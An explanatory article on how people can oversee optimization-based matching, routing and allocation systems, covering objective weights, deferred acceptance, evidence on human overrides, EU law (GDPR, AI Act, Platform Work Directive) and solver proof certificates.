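# Human oversight of matching, routing and allocation systems too large to check by hand

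## What these systems compute and why one decision cannot be judged alone

Matching, routing and allocation systems are computer programs that decide who gets what when places are scarce or when many people's arrangements have to fit together. A matching system pairs people with places or with one another, such as pupils with schools or kidney donors with patients. A routing system decides which vehicle makes which stops, and in what order. An allocation system divides a limited supply, such as clinic hours or donated lungs, among the people who need it. Many of these systems use an optimizer, a program that searches the permitted combinations of decisions for one that scores best on a stated objective. Others follow a fixed procedure that builds an assignment round by round.

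Human oversight of such a system means that a person or body can tell whether it works as it should and can correct it when it does not. A reviewer can check a loan decision by reading the file and asking whether the answer was right. This method doesn't work for matching, routing and allocation systems, because there are far too many possible combinations to read and a single assignment, considered on its own, often has no right answer to compare it with. Faster computers help only with the number of combinations.

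### Variables, constraints, objective and weights

The variables of an optimization problem are the decisions still to be made, written as numbers. A yes-or-no decision becomes a variable that can be 1 or 0. Constraints are the conditions every permitted solution must meet, such as a limit on hours or seats. The objective is the formula the optimizer maximizes or minimizes, and a weight is a number in that formula that sets how much one aim counts relative to another. An instance is one concrete problem with all the data filled in.

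Bertsimas and Delarue give a real example in *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations*, based on a summer programme at Boston's public schools. Each pairing of a pupil with a school has a variable that equals 1 if the pupil attends that school. The constraints give each pupil exactly one school and keep classrooms and buildings within their capacity. The optimizer minimizes the total distance between pupils and their schools, plus a weight γ times the number of classrooms the district has to staff. A larger γ means fewer classrooms and longer journeys. The data don't determine γ, so somebody has to choose it.

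Planners began writing down the objective fairly recently. George Dantzig, who developed the simplex method for solving linear programs, recalled in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* (1981) that the planning model he built for the US Air Force in 1946 had no objective. Planners had no practical way to compare all the possible plans, so they relied on "ad hoc ground rules issued by those in authority". By mid-1947 he had decided that the objective must be explicit. This helped oversight as well as computing, because outsiders can read a formula and argue with it.

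### The number of combinations

Suppose 50 people each need one of 50 places. The first person can go to any of the 50, the next to any of the remaining 49, and so on, which gives 50 × 49 × … × 1 (written 50!), or about 3 × 10^64, possible assignments. A computer that checked a billion assignments a second would need roughly 10^48 years to check them all. Dantzig made the same point with 70 people and 70 jobs, a problem that an Earth filled with such computers would not have finished even if they had all been running since the big bang.

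A problem can have a huge number of possible solutions and still be quick to solve. In their part of the survey *Operational Research* (2023), Silvano Martello and Paolo Toth note that the Hungarian algorithm finds an optimal assignment in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of people. It handles instances with millions of variables in seconds on an ordinary computer. But for most problems in this family, including vehicle routing and most scheduling, nobody has found a method that is fast on every instance.

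Those problems are NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be quickly translated into it, so a quick method for one NP-hard problem would give a quick method for every problem in NP. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) lists as examples the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a set of cities), the knapsack problem (finding the most valuable load that fits a limited space) and integer linear programming (the general form in which some variables must be whole numbers). With the best algorithms now known, the worst-case number of steps grows at least exponentially with the problem's size.

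Whether fast methods exist is the P versus NP question. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described it as unsolved on 28 November 2026. On the same day, Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) reported talk of unpublished breakthroughs. A fast method would shorten the search, but somebody would still have to choose γ.

Solvers, the commercial programs that do this work, can still handle many real instances because NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and practical problems usually have structure that a program can exploit. The most successful approach is branch and bound. The solver splits the possible solutions into groups and calculates a limit on how good any solution in each group could be. It often does this by temporarily allowing fractions, which turns the problem into a much easier linear program. If the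 limit is worse than a solution the solver has already found, it discards the whole group without checking each member.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that the best solvers of 2020 handled problems with whole-number variables about 1,000 times faster than those of 2001. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 20 and better algorithms for about 50. The speedup varied widely between problems. The solving time for one instance fell from more than 32 hours to under 3 seconds, while another became only 33 times faster. Alibaba, Huawei and others have since released solvers, and *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* places some of them among the top performers on standard benchmarks. An organization can therefore often get a very good answer to a problem that its staff could never work through by hand,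 but it cannot assume this for every instance.

### The clinic-day example

A small example shows why the answer for one person has no correctness of its own. A clinic has 8 hours in a day. Ten ordinary patients need 1 hour each, and three hard-to-treat patients need 2 hours each. Treating any hard-to-treat patient first costs 1 hour of set-up, which the clinic pays once however many of them it treats. The objective is the number of all patients treated plus w times the number of hard-to-treat patients treated. If n is the number of ordinary patients treated and h the number of hard-to-treat patients treated, the problem is:

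maximize (n + h) + w × h

subject to n + 2h + s ≤ 8, where s is 1 if h is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

An ordinary patient thus adds 1 to the score and a hard-to-treat patient adds 1 + w. With thirteen patients there are 2^13 = 8,192 ways to choose whom to treat, and 3,466 of them fit into the day. Only four need comparing, the best plan for each possible number of hard-to-treat patients:

| Hard-to-treat patients treated | Hours they take, with set-up | Ordinary patients treated | Plan (all treated, hard-to-treat treated) | Score |
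|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | (8,0) | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | (6,1) | 6 + w |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | (5,2) | 5 + 2w |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | (4,3) | 4 + 3w |

At w = 1 the plan (8,0) scores highest, with 8 points against 7 for each of the others. At w = 2 the plan (4,3) scores highest, with 10. The best plan changes at w = 4/3, where 4 + 3w equals 8. Below that value, the clinic turns away every hard-to-treat patient. Above it, the clinic treats all three and seven ordinary patients lose their appointments, even though no patient's condition has changed.

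Rosa is one of three hard-to-treat patients. When w is 1.5, the plan (4,3) scores 8.5, which beats the 8 from treating eight ordinary patients, so she gets her treatment. If the other two hard-to-treat patients cancel, the best plan that includes her is (6,1), which scores 7.5, and the clinic does better by treating only ordinary patients. Rosa loses her place, even though fewer patients are competing for time, because no one is left to share the set-up hour with her.

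Whether she is treated also depends on the ordinary patients' data. If only five ordinary patients had come, the clinic would treat one hard-to-treat patient even at w = 0, because those six patients would exactly fill the day.

A doctor who reads Rosa's file can confirm that she is hard to treat and needs two hours. This check is worth doing because a wrong entry could change the whole plan. But the doctor can't tell from the file whether Rosa should be treated today, because that depends on the twelve other patients and on w.

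With the same numbers, a solver can avoid checking every selection one by one. Once it has a plan worth 8.5, it can discard every selection made up only of ordinary patients. Each of these patients takes an hour, so none of the 1,013 such selections that fit into the day can score above 8.

### Where the value judgements sit

A value-laden tradeoff is a choice in which more of one aim means less of another, the gains and losses fall on different people, and no fact or calculation settles how much of one aim is worth giving up for the other. The weight w is the clearest example and the easiest to find, but a reader who looks only at the weights will miss many others.

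The clinic could set w to 0 and add a constraint that at least one hard-to-treat patient must be treated. The result is (6,1), which includes one hard-to-treat patient but treats two fewer patients in total. Anyone who read only the objective would see no preference for hard-to-treat patients. Bertsimas and Delarue describe the same change in their school model. A district can replace γ with a chosen ceiling on total distance and minimize the number of classrooms within that limit, a method they call "almost equivalent".

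Breaking a tie is also a policy choice, though an easy one to miss. At w = 1 the clinic treats eight of its ten ordinary patients, and the 45 ways to pick them all score the same. The software will return one of these, perhaps because of the order of names in a file. Choosing by lottery or by time spent waiting would be a different policy and could select different patients. School districts commonly draw lots between pupils with equal claims, and the form of the lottery matters too. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003), in *School Choice*, note that under deferred acceptance, a separate draw at each school is likely to leave pupils with worse assignments than necessary, and that a single draw for all schools avoids this extra loss.

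The least visible choices are in the order of steps. The full Boston problem was "too large to formulate directly", so Bertsimas and Delarue split it. Their method first assigns pupils to schools, then draws up bus routes, and only then sets start times and bus schedules. The routes do not exist yet at the assignment step, so the method uses distance in place of the real cost of the buses. This worsens the results. Adding a repair step that could still move pupils between schools improved results on synthetic data by up to 20%. Assigning schools before routing buses was a technical convenience, but it also determines which considerations enter early enough to affect a child's school. The order in which a school fills its reserved and open places, called the processing order, has similar effects.

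### Deferred acceptance: no weights, same difficulty

Deferred acceptance is a good test of whether a procedure that does not add up weighted scores gives each person a decision that stands by itself. Applicants propose to schools in order of preference, and schools hold the best proposals until no rejections remain. Gale and Shapley introduced the procedure in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted 2013). According to *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, it now underlies a number of labour-market clearinghouses as well as school choice in Boston and New York City. In public school choice, the best proposals are those with the highest priority under the district's rules, which may favour siblings of current pupils or children who live nearby.

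This three-pupil example comes from Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, with names added. Three schools, North, South and East, have one seat each. Ana wants South, then North, then East. Ben and Cleo both want North, then South, then East. North's priority order is Ana, Cleo, Ben. South and East both use the order Ben, Ana, Cleo.

1. Ana proposes to South, Ben and Cleo to North. North holds Cleo, who has priority over Ben, and rejects him.
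2. Ben proposes to South. He has priority over Ana there, so South holds him and rejects her.
3. Ana proposes to North, where she comes before Cleo. North holds Ana and rejects Cleo.
4. Cleo proposes to South, which keeps Ben and rejects her.
5. Cleo proposes to East, which has a free seat. No rejections remain, and the held proposals become final.

Ana and Ben each get their second choice, Ana at North and Ben at South, while Cleo gets her last choice. Ana and Ben would both be happier if they swapped, and Cleo would be no worse off. But the procedure rules out the swap because Ben would then hold a seat at North that Cleo wants and has a stronger claim to. Cleo would then have what economists call justified envy, which deferred acceptance guarantees nobody will have.

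Cleo's application gained her nothing, but without it Ana and Ben would both have got their first choices in the first round. An explanation of why Ben is at South has to include what Cleo asked for and where Ana stood in the queue at North.

Putting priorities ahead of the swap is also a value judgement, and so is choosing which side proposes. A matching is stable if no applicant and college would both want to break it to be matched with each other. Gale and Shapley proved that when applicants propose, each does at least as well as in any other stable matching. When colleges propose, they get this advantage instead. In one of the paper's examples, with three people on each side, everyone on the proposing side gets their first choice and everyone on the other side gets their last.

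### Four things a person can oversee

If a single decision should not be inspected on its own, people can still inspect the rule, the computation, the overall results and individual complaints.

The rule is everything people fixed before the data came in: the objective and its weights, the constraints, the tie-breaks and the order of steps. Overseeing the clinic's rule means asking why w is 1.5 and who chose it. This requires a written rule, which organizations do not always have. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez cite a 2001 case in which the Supreme Court of Mississippi found a school district's refusal of a transfer arbitrary because no written record set out the policy behind it.

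Overseeing the computation means checking that the program did what the rule prescribes. In this example, that means checking that 8.5 is the highest possible score for these thirteen patients when w = 1.5. This question has a right answer, and nobody has to read 3,466 selections to confirm it. But the check is narrow, because a correct computation can still apply a weight that no responsible person ever considered.

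Overall results are the system's combined effects on people, such as how many hard-to-treat patients the clinic treats in a year or how far pupils from each neighbourhood travel. They also make it possible to compare rules. Sönmez (2023), in *Minimalist Market Design*, recalls telling Turkish officials in 1997 that their university admissions procedure gave every student the worst assignment possible under any procedure that respected exam scores and filled the seats. The officials ran his proposed alternative, deferred acceptance with students proposing, on that year's data, which covered more than a million students. The two procedures produced identical assignments, and the officials kept the one they had. Sönmez's theorem was correct about what the old procedure could do, but it took the officials' test to find that switching would have made no difference in 1997. One year's agreement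 is weak evidence about later years, however, and the students may have tailored their stated preferences to the old procedure.

Answering one person's complaint requires checking whether the data were right and whether others in the same position were treated the same way. In a Wisconsin case from 2000, which Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez cite, a school district refused a pupil for lack of space after admitting three others despite the same lack of space. The court of appeals compared him with those three and held the refusal arbitrary, without needing to decide whether he deserved a seat. Sometimes a published figure lets people make the comparison themselves. Where exam scores set the priorities, Sönmez explains, an assignment is free of justified envy exactly when a list of cutoff scores, one per school, can account for it. A rejected applicant can then compare her own score with the cutoff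 without seeing anyone else's file.

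## Human review of single decisions: what the law asks and what reviewers achieve

Laws and official guidelines on automated decisions often have an official or manager approve or override what a program proposes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Fourteen stress that the human decision-maker keeps discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none of them defines it precisely.

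Human review can help when a case doesn't fit the rules that people fixed in advance. A caseworker who talks to someone may learn a fact that no database holds, and a reviewer who looks at every result might catch the program's mistakes before they do harm. But the reviewer has to be able to see what matters to the decision, tell a bad decision from a good one, and change a bad decision without harming other people. Optimizers make all three harder, especially the last.

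### Seeing what matters

Reviewers often have information that the program lacks. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied workers in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm prescribes which items go into which box and in what order. The workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some did so because they had more information than the algorithm and found a better solution. Others were unwilling or unable to follow a complicated instruction exactly. On balance, the departures made packing slower.

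Alibaba still let workers override the packing instructions, but the researchers built an algorithm that predicted which packages a worker was likely to move to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages beforehand. In a randomized field experiment, this cut the rate of switching to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% for the targeted packages, and their average packing time by 4.5%. The workers' overrides were useful evidence of what was wrong with the instructions, even though they made things worse on average.

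Delivery drivers depart from their plans far more often. Dieter, Caron and Schryen, in *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing*, cite a study of a large soft-drinks company in Mexico and the United States, whose drivers did not follow the planned tour in three out of four deliveries. Drivers may deviate because they know where to park and when streets get jammed, which can make their tour better than the planned one, or just because they like a familiar road. Records of the routes driven can't distinguish these motives unless someone also asks the drivers.

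The harm done by such departures is harder to establish. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, analysed 1.4 million package deliveries in Shanghai. They trained a model to predict travel times, used it to compute the fastest route through each courier's remaining stops, and compared this with the order the courier chose. At the median, the couriers' routes had a predicted travel time 54% above the optimum. Couriers strongly favoured the nearest stop, especially in rush hour and when they had many packages left. This is a natural mistake for someone who decides one stop at a time, because the extra travel time only appears later in the route.

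I would not read the 54% as the price of human judgement, though.

The researchers did not know what navigation tools the couriers had, so some couriers may never have seen a recommended route to depart from. Actual travel times exceeded the model's predictions by a median of 51%. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul take this as a sign that couriers had no better information about traffic than the model used, but it also means the predictions used to calculate the "optimal" routes were often far too low.

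Evidence from shops is mixed. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car-parts retailer. Merchants who overrode the company's decision tool lowered profits overall, but they beat it on products whose sales were still growing, where past data are a poor guide. *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (Kwon, 2024) examines how store managers can raise labour productivity by overriding a tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. Amazon's warehouse managers ignored staffing recommendations because, they complained, the software could fail to account for urgency and pull workers away from areas that needed extra hands, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*.

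Local knowledge can also mislead. When a product sells out, its sales record understates demand, so a manager who trusts the record will order too little next time. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* traces some empty shelves to managers who cut automated orders for this reason. Blocking only the suspect cuts reduced shortages with a reasonable increase in stock, and managers could still make other changes.

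### Telling a bad decision from a good one

Even a reviewer with all the relevant facts has to judge when the program is wrong. Green argues that people are bad at this. They tend to defer to automated advice, which is called automation bias, and training reduces this tendency but doesn't eliminate it. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override risk-score recommendations to release defendants, and studies in several places found that they did so more harshly for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

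Explanations, the usual remedy, have a poor record too. In some of the experiments that Green reviews, explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. Staff at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did override many of their screening tool's errors, but Green treats this as an exception.

Most of this research concerns predictions about one person at a time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, and later events can sometimes show that such a prediction was wrong. Rosa's reviewer has even less to learn from, because nothing that happens to Rosa afterwards can show whether the clinic should have treated her instead of someone else.

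The best recent evidence on public officials comes from Sweden, where *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at the public employment service in 2022. An algorithm predicted each jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months and recommended either searching alone or joining a support programme. Caseworkers saw the recommendation and could depart from it, though some departures needed a committee's approval. On average they departed in 13.5% of cases. Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing whom they would meet, so they were paired with caseworkers almost at random, and the caseworkers' results can be compared.

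Judging the caseworkers is still difficult, because nobody can observe how a jobseeker sent to a programme would have done without it. To address this, Rambjer takes all jobseekers above a given score and compares caseworkers by the share of this group they let search alone, which for some is nearly everyone. Rambjer plots each caseworker's results against that share and extends the line to 100% to estimate how many in the whole group would have found work unaided. Repeating this at many scores shows what would have happened if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm's ranking.

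Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm at identifying jobseekers who could manage alone. Among jobseekers left to search alone, the share who found full-time work was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the algorithm had referred the same proportion of people to programmes. Departures from the algorithm's recommendations also seem to have lowered employment overall. Compared with never departing, the average departure rate was associated with a 1.4 percentage point drop in full-time employment within six months. The estimate at twelve months was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

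The algorithm these caseworkers failed to beat classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. The agency replaced it in 2023.

Caseworkers had to record a reason when they departed from one type of recommendation, so we can see where their judgement worked. As a benchmark, 55.6% of jobseekers would have found work within six months if everyone had searched alone.

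| Reason for letting the jobseeker search alone | Cases | Employment rate compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Already working to some degree, or about to start a job | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Caseworker judged the chance of finding work to be high | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Jobseeker declined the programme | 195 | 32 points lower |

Caseworkers were right to act on a job offer, a concrete fact that was missing from the algorithm's data. Their general impressions were also worth something. They did badly when they gave way to people who didn't want help, although they may have been trying to respect a refusal. This is a problem for override studies generally, because a reviewer who pursues a different goal from the program's will look mistaken when judged by the program's measure.

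Rambjer also found a loss that no reviewer of single cases would have noticed. The agency compared the algorithm's scores with a cutoff that rose with the time a person had been unemployed, which moved places in programmes towards people who had been out of work longer. This ranked people about one percentage point worse on the same measure than using the scores alone, a loss nearly as large as that from all the caseworkers' departures. The agency may have thought the loss acceptable, but it came from the choice of rule, and the caseworkers could not see the scores behind it.

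### Changing one decision without harming others

Rambjer's analysis assumes that one jobseeker's assignment does not affect another's results. Most of Green's examples also fit this assumption, since a judge who releases one defendant doesn't have to jail another. The assumption fails in a matching or allocation system, where overriding one person's result also affects people whose files the reviewer has not opened.

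Suppose the clinic sets w = 1, so the optimizer fills the day with eight ordinary patients. A doctor reviews Rosa's case, decides that she cannot wait, and overrides the plan. Rosa needs two hours plus the set-up hour, so three ordinary patients lose their appointments, and the score falls from 8 to 7. A second doctor then overrides the plan for another hard-to-treat patient. The set-up hour is already in the schedule, so this override displaces only two patients, and the score stays at 7. If the doctors had acted in the other order, Rosa's override would have displaced only two patients and left the score unchanged.

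The harm an override does therefore depends on which other overrides came before it, and no patient's file records that.

The clinic could handle Rosa's case better by adding a constraint that she must be treated and solving the problem again. The new plan would still fit into eight hours, and comparing it with the old one would show the doctor who had lost a place before she chose between them. If she thinks that hard-to-treat patients in general deserve more, she should argue for a larger w, because individual overrides would help only the patients whose doctors speak up.

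Overrides can also break a guarantee that covers everyone. An official who let Ana and Ben swap schools in the three-pupil example would break deferred acceptance's guarantee against justified envy. Organ allocation has the same problem when someone receives an organ ahead of patients higher on the list.

### Dividing the work between program and person

One way to keep human judgement without overrides is to give people some of the decisions outright. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called CoMatch that does this. Suppose n patients need appointment slots, and the program has a score for each pairing of patient and slot, an estimate of how likely the patient is to attend. The program matches only n − b patients, choosing the set of matches with the highest total score within the limits on each slot.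 A person then matches the other b patients to the remaining places. The person cannot displace anyone the program has already matched, which avoids the problem of the clinic's two doctors.

The system learns the best value of b by trying different values and tracking the results. The program does everything at b = 0, and the person does everything at b = n. The best b can't do worse on average than either of them alone, because both extremes are among the options. This guarantee is modest, since the best b may turn out to be one of those extremes.

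To test the idea, the researchers recruited 800 people online to complete 6,400 matching tasks for a fictional hospital. Each task had 20 patients and ten slots with two places each. Participants had two minutes per task to match between 5 and 20 of the patients. The combined results were best when people matched 18 patients and the program matched two. For the top 40% of participants, results were best without the program.

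These numbers are weak evidence of how good human judgement is in real allocation, because the researchers deliberately gave the program inaccurate scores and showed participants accurate ones, along with a running total of how well they were doing. Participants never saw the program's matches, so the experiment did not test whether people can review them. The time limit may also explain part of the drop beyond 18 patients, since the system filled in unfinished assignments at random. The experiment does show that people with better information can improve a matching when the program leaves them a problem small enough to solve. With 2,000 patients, either b would have to be a tiny share of the total, or many people would have to work on separate pieces without seeing how they fit together.

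Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which would move the main effort to the stage before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any planned human review works. The public or an elected body would then have to examine and approve this justification. If the algorithm leaves out something essential, the agency should change it or stop using it, since reviewers can't be relied on to make up for the omission. Green also worries that case-by-case review lets the leaders who chose a faulty system blame the employee who failed to catch its errors.

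The proposal suits optimizers well because it focuses on the rule, which includes choices such as w. It helps less when someone's data were entered wrongly, because a person has to look at the case to correct the record. Green would still allow this kind of review but would no longer treat it as the main safeguard.

### The General Data Protection Regulation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

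Green points out that the word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organization can add an employee who approves everything. Regulators have said that token approval does not count as human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender formally decides.

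Article 15 also gives people subject to such decisions the right to request meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences for them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the organization must explain intelligibly how it used the person's data to reach the result, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. Researchers have proposed counterfactual explanations for this task. The court's standard is demanding for an optimizer because each person's result also depends on everyone else's data.

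The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these articles to matching on 4 April 2023, in cases drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. With "batched matching", Uber looks for the best pairings across a group of nearby drivers and passengers. A lower court had held in 2021 that the drivers had not shown that this significantly affected them. The Court of Appeal disagreed, treated the automated allocation of rides as a decision covered by Article 22, and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the logic behind the allocation. Ola had to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and fraud scores to allocate work.

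In a related case about drivers who had lost their Uber accounts, the court found that the staff involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic. The rulings on matching gave drivers a right to information but did not require Uber to have a person approve each ride, which would hardly be possible for a system that pairs people within seconds.

### The AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the weakness shown in Green's evidence. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assigning people to schools and allocating tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits.

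These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as school assignment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

Many optimizers may fall outside the EU's AI Act. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed search and optimization methods as AI techniques, but the final Act dropped that list. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude systems for improving mathematical optimization. That exclusion mainly concerns tools that speed up or approximate established methods in technical fields, and it does not settle whether the Act covers a program that assigns children to schools.

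The Act most likely covers a system that feeds machine-learned predictions into an optimizer, as CoMatch does, but not a classical optimizer that works from a written objective and constraints. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final answer. If this reading is right, a school district could avoid Article 14 by using a classical optimizer, even though the effect on pupils would be the same.

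### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 avoids this problem because it applies whether or not a system counts as AI. It covers electronic systems that take or support decisions significantly affecting people who work through digital platforms, including decisions about their pay and access to work. It also applies when a person is involved in the decision, so a platform cannot avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer.

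Its review duties cover both single decisions and whole systems. A worker can ask for an explanation of a decision and request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their systems' decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps that can include changing the system or ceasing to use it. This evaluation is close to the institutional oversight that Green recommends, although it happens after the system is in use and does not require public approval.

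Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a driver in a country that is late cannot normally rely on it directly against a platform.

The directive also requires a platform to correct a decision that infringed a worker's rights, or to offer adequate compensation where correction is impossible. For example, a platform can't reassign a ride that went to the wrong driver yesterday, but it can pay the driver who lost it. This puts right at least part of the harm without taking a ride from another driver.

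## Checking that the system followed its stated rule

Even if a doctor can't tell from Rosa's file whether the clinic should treat her today, the doctor can still check whether the program found the best plan under the clinic's rule. This is often far easier than making the plan.

When w = 1 at the clinic, an ordinary patient adds 1 point and takes 1 hour. A hard-to-treat patient adds 2 points and takes 2 hours, plus the set-up hour if she is the first such patient. No patient adds more than 1 point per hour, so 8 hours cannot yield more than 8 points. The plan (8,0) scores 8, so no plan can beat it.

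### Dual bounds and the optimality gap

The limit of 8 points is a dual bound, a score that no permitted plan can beat. The score of any plan the solver finds is a lower limit, because the best possible score is at least that high. The optimality gap is the distance between the two limits, and it is zero at w = 1.

At w = 1.5, the score is n + 2.5h, which equals (n + 2h) + 0.5h. The first part cannot exceed 8 because the day has 8 hours, and the second cannot exceed 1.5 because there are only three hard-to-treat patients. So no plan scores above 9.5. The plan (4,3) scores 8.5. If the clinic stopped its solver here, it would know that this plan is at most 1 point short of the best, but not whether a better plan exists.

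Splitting the problem into two cases closes the gap. If the clinic treats no hard-to-treat patients, it scores at most 8. If it treats at least one, the set-up takes an hour, so n + 2h is at most 7 and the score is at most 7 + 1.5 = 8.5. Every plan falls into one of these two cases, so 8.5 is the best possible score.

Branch and bound produces proofs of this kind, though a real instance can need millions of cases. Linear programs, which allow fractions, always have a short proof of the best score. The proof consists of one number for each limit, such as the one point per hour above. Economists call this number a shadow price. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) notes that whole-number problems have no such guarantee of a short proof. Anyone can quickly confirm that a plan meets the constraints and add up its score, but confirming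 that no better plan exists may mean working through a very long file.

### Blocking pairs

Deferred acceptance has no score to bound, so the check is a search for blocking pairs. A blocking pair is a pupil and a school where the pupil prefers that school to her own, and the school has a free seat or gave one to somebody with lower priority. If no such pair exists, and nobody got a school they find unacceptable, the matching is stable.

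Checking the three-pupil example takes four comparisons. Ana is at North and prefers South, but Ben comes before her there. Ben is at South and prefers North, but Ana comes before him there. Cleo is at East and prefers both other schools, but at each one the pupil who holds the seat comes before her. If Ana and Ben swapped seats, the check would find that Cleo prefers North to East and comes before Ben at North.

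A stable matching doesn't prove that the district ran deferred acceptance, since the same applications can have several stable matchings. Anyone who holds all the data can find out whether it did by running the procedure again.

### Proof logs

Rerunning an optimizer is less convincing, because a bug in the solver would produce the same wrong answer twice. Solvers are also too large to prove correct in full. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) calls such a proof unrealistic and recommends a certificate for each solved instance instead.

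Proof logging produces such a certificate. As the solver works, it records each conclusion and the rule that justifies it. A separate, much simpler program then checks this log line by line. The practice became common among SAT solvers, which determine whether any combination of yes-or-no values satisfies a set of logical conditions. According to *The Refutation Gap* (2026), the main track of the SAT solvers' competition has required proof logs for about a decade.

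Optimization needs a format that can handle numbers. VeriPB, a proof format with its own checker, works with inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, such as the clinic's limit on hours. Jabs, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability*, set out its basic rules. A solver may use the fact that no variable is below 0 or above 1, add inequalities together, or divide an inequality and round, since the variables are whole numbers. For the clinic at w = 1, a log could run as follows:

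1. The hours limit gives n + 2h + s ≤ 8.
2. Suppose a plan scores better than 8. Then n + 2h ≥ 9.
3. Together these give s ≤ −1.
4. But s is at least 0, which is a contradiction, so no better plan exists.

Solvers also take shortcuts that discard valid plans. The clinic's ten ordinary patients are interchangeable in the formula, so a solver can check just one of the 45 ways to choose eight of them. VeriPB accepts such a step if the log contains a proof that every discarded plan has a replacement at least as good.

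The checker can have bugs too. While preparing their experiments, Jabs and colleagues reported bugs in both VeriPB and the SAT solver they used, and the developers fixed them. CakePB, which also checks these logs, has a machine-checked proof that it is correct. *PBLean* (2026) presents another checker, which runs inside Lean, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

Jabs and colleagues also extended proof logging from a single best solution to a whole tradeoff frontier, the set of solutions that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Each time their solver finds a solution, it adds a constraint that excludes that solution and all others that are no better on any objective. The solver stops when no solutions remain, and the log contains a proof that none do.

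If the clinic's two aims are to maximize the number of patients treated and the number of hard-to-treat patients treated, the frontier consists of (8,0), (6,1), (5,2) and (4,3). A certificate would show an official choosing among these four that the list was not missing (6,2). It guarantees only one solution for each point, so it would not list all 45 ways to carry out (8,0).

The researchers tested this on 300 benchmark instances with two to five objectives. Writing the log lengthened solving by 14% to 29% on average, depending on the algorithm. Checking the log took roughly 20 to 50 times as long as solving, on average. A school district that makes its assignments once a year could wait two days to check an hour's computation, but a ride-hailing company could not check every batch of rides this slowly. Checking can take less computation with only one objective. *The Refutation Gap* cites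 a toolchain by Koops and colleagues that uses VeriPB and CakePB, with overheads they describe as close to those of SAT solving.

### Certificates for mixed-integer programs

Many scheduling and routing problems mix yes-or-no decisions with quantities that can take fractional values, such as arrival times. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced a certificate format called VIPR for these mixed-integer programs. A VIPR file is a sequence of statements that a reader can verify one at a time, without knowing how solvers work. The only steps allowed are combining constraints, splitting into cases, and rounding. The clinic's proof at w = 1.5 uses the first two. Rounding would justify the statement that 7 hours hold at most three two-hour appointments, because the number of appointments must be whole and 3.5 rounds down to 3.

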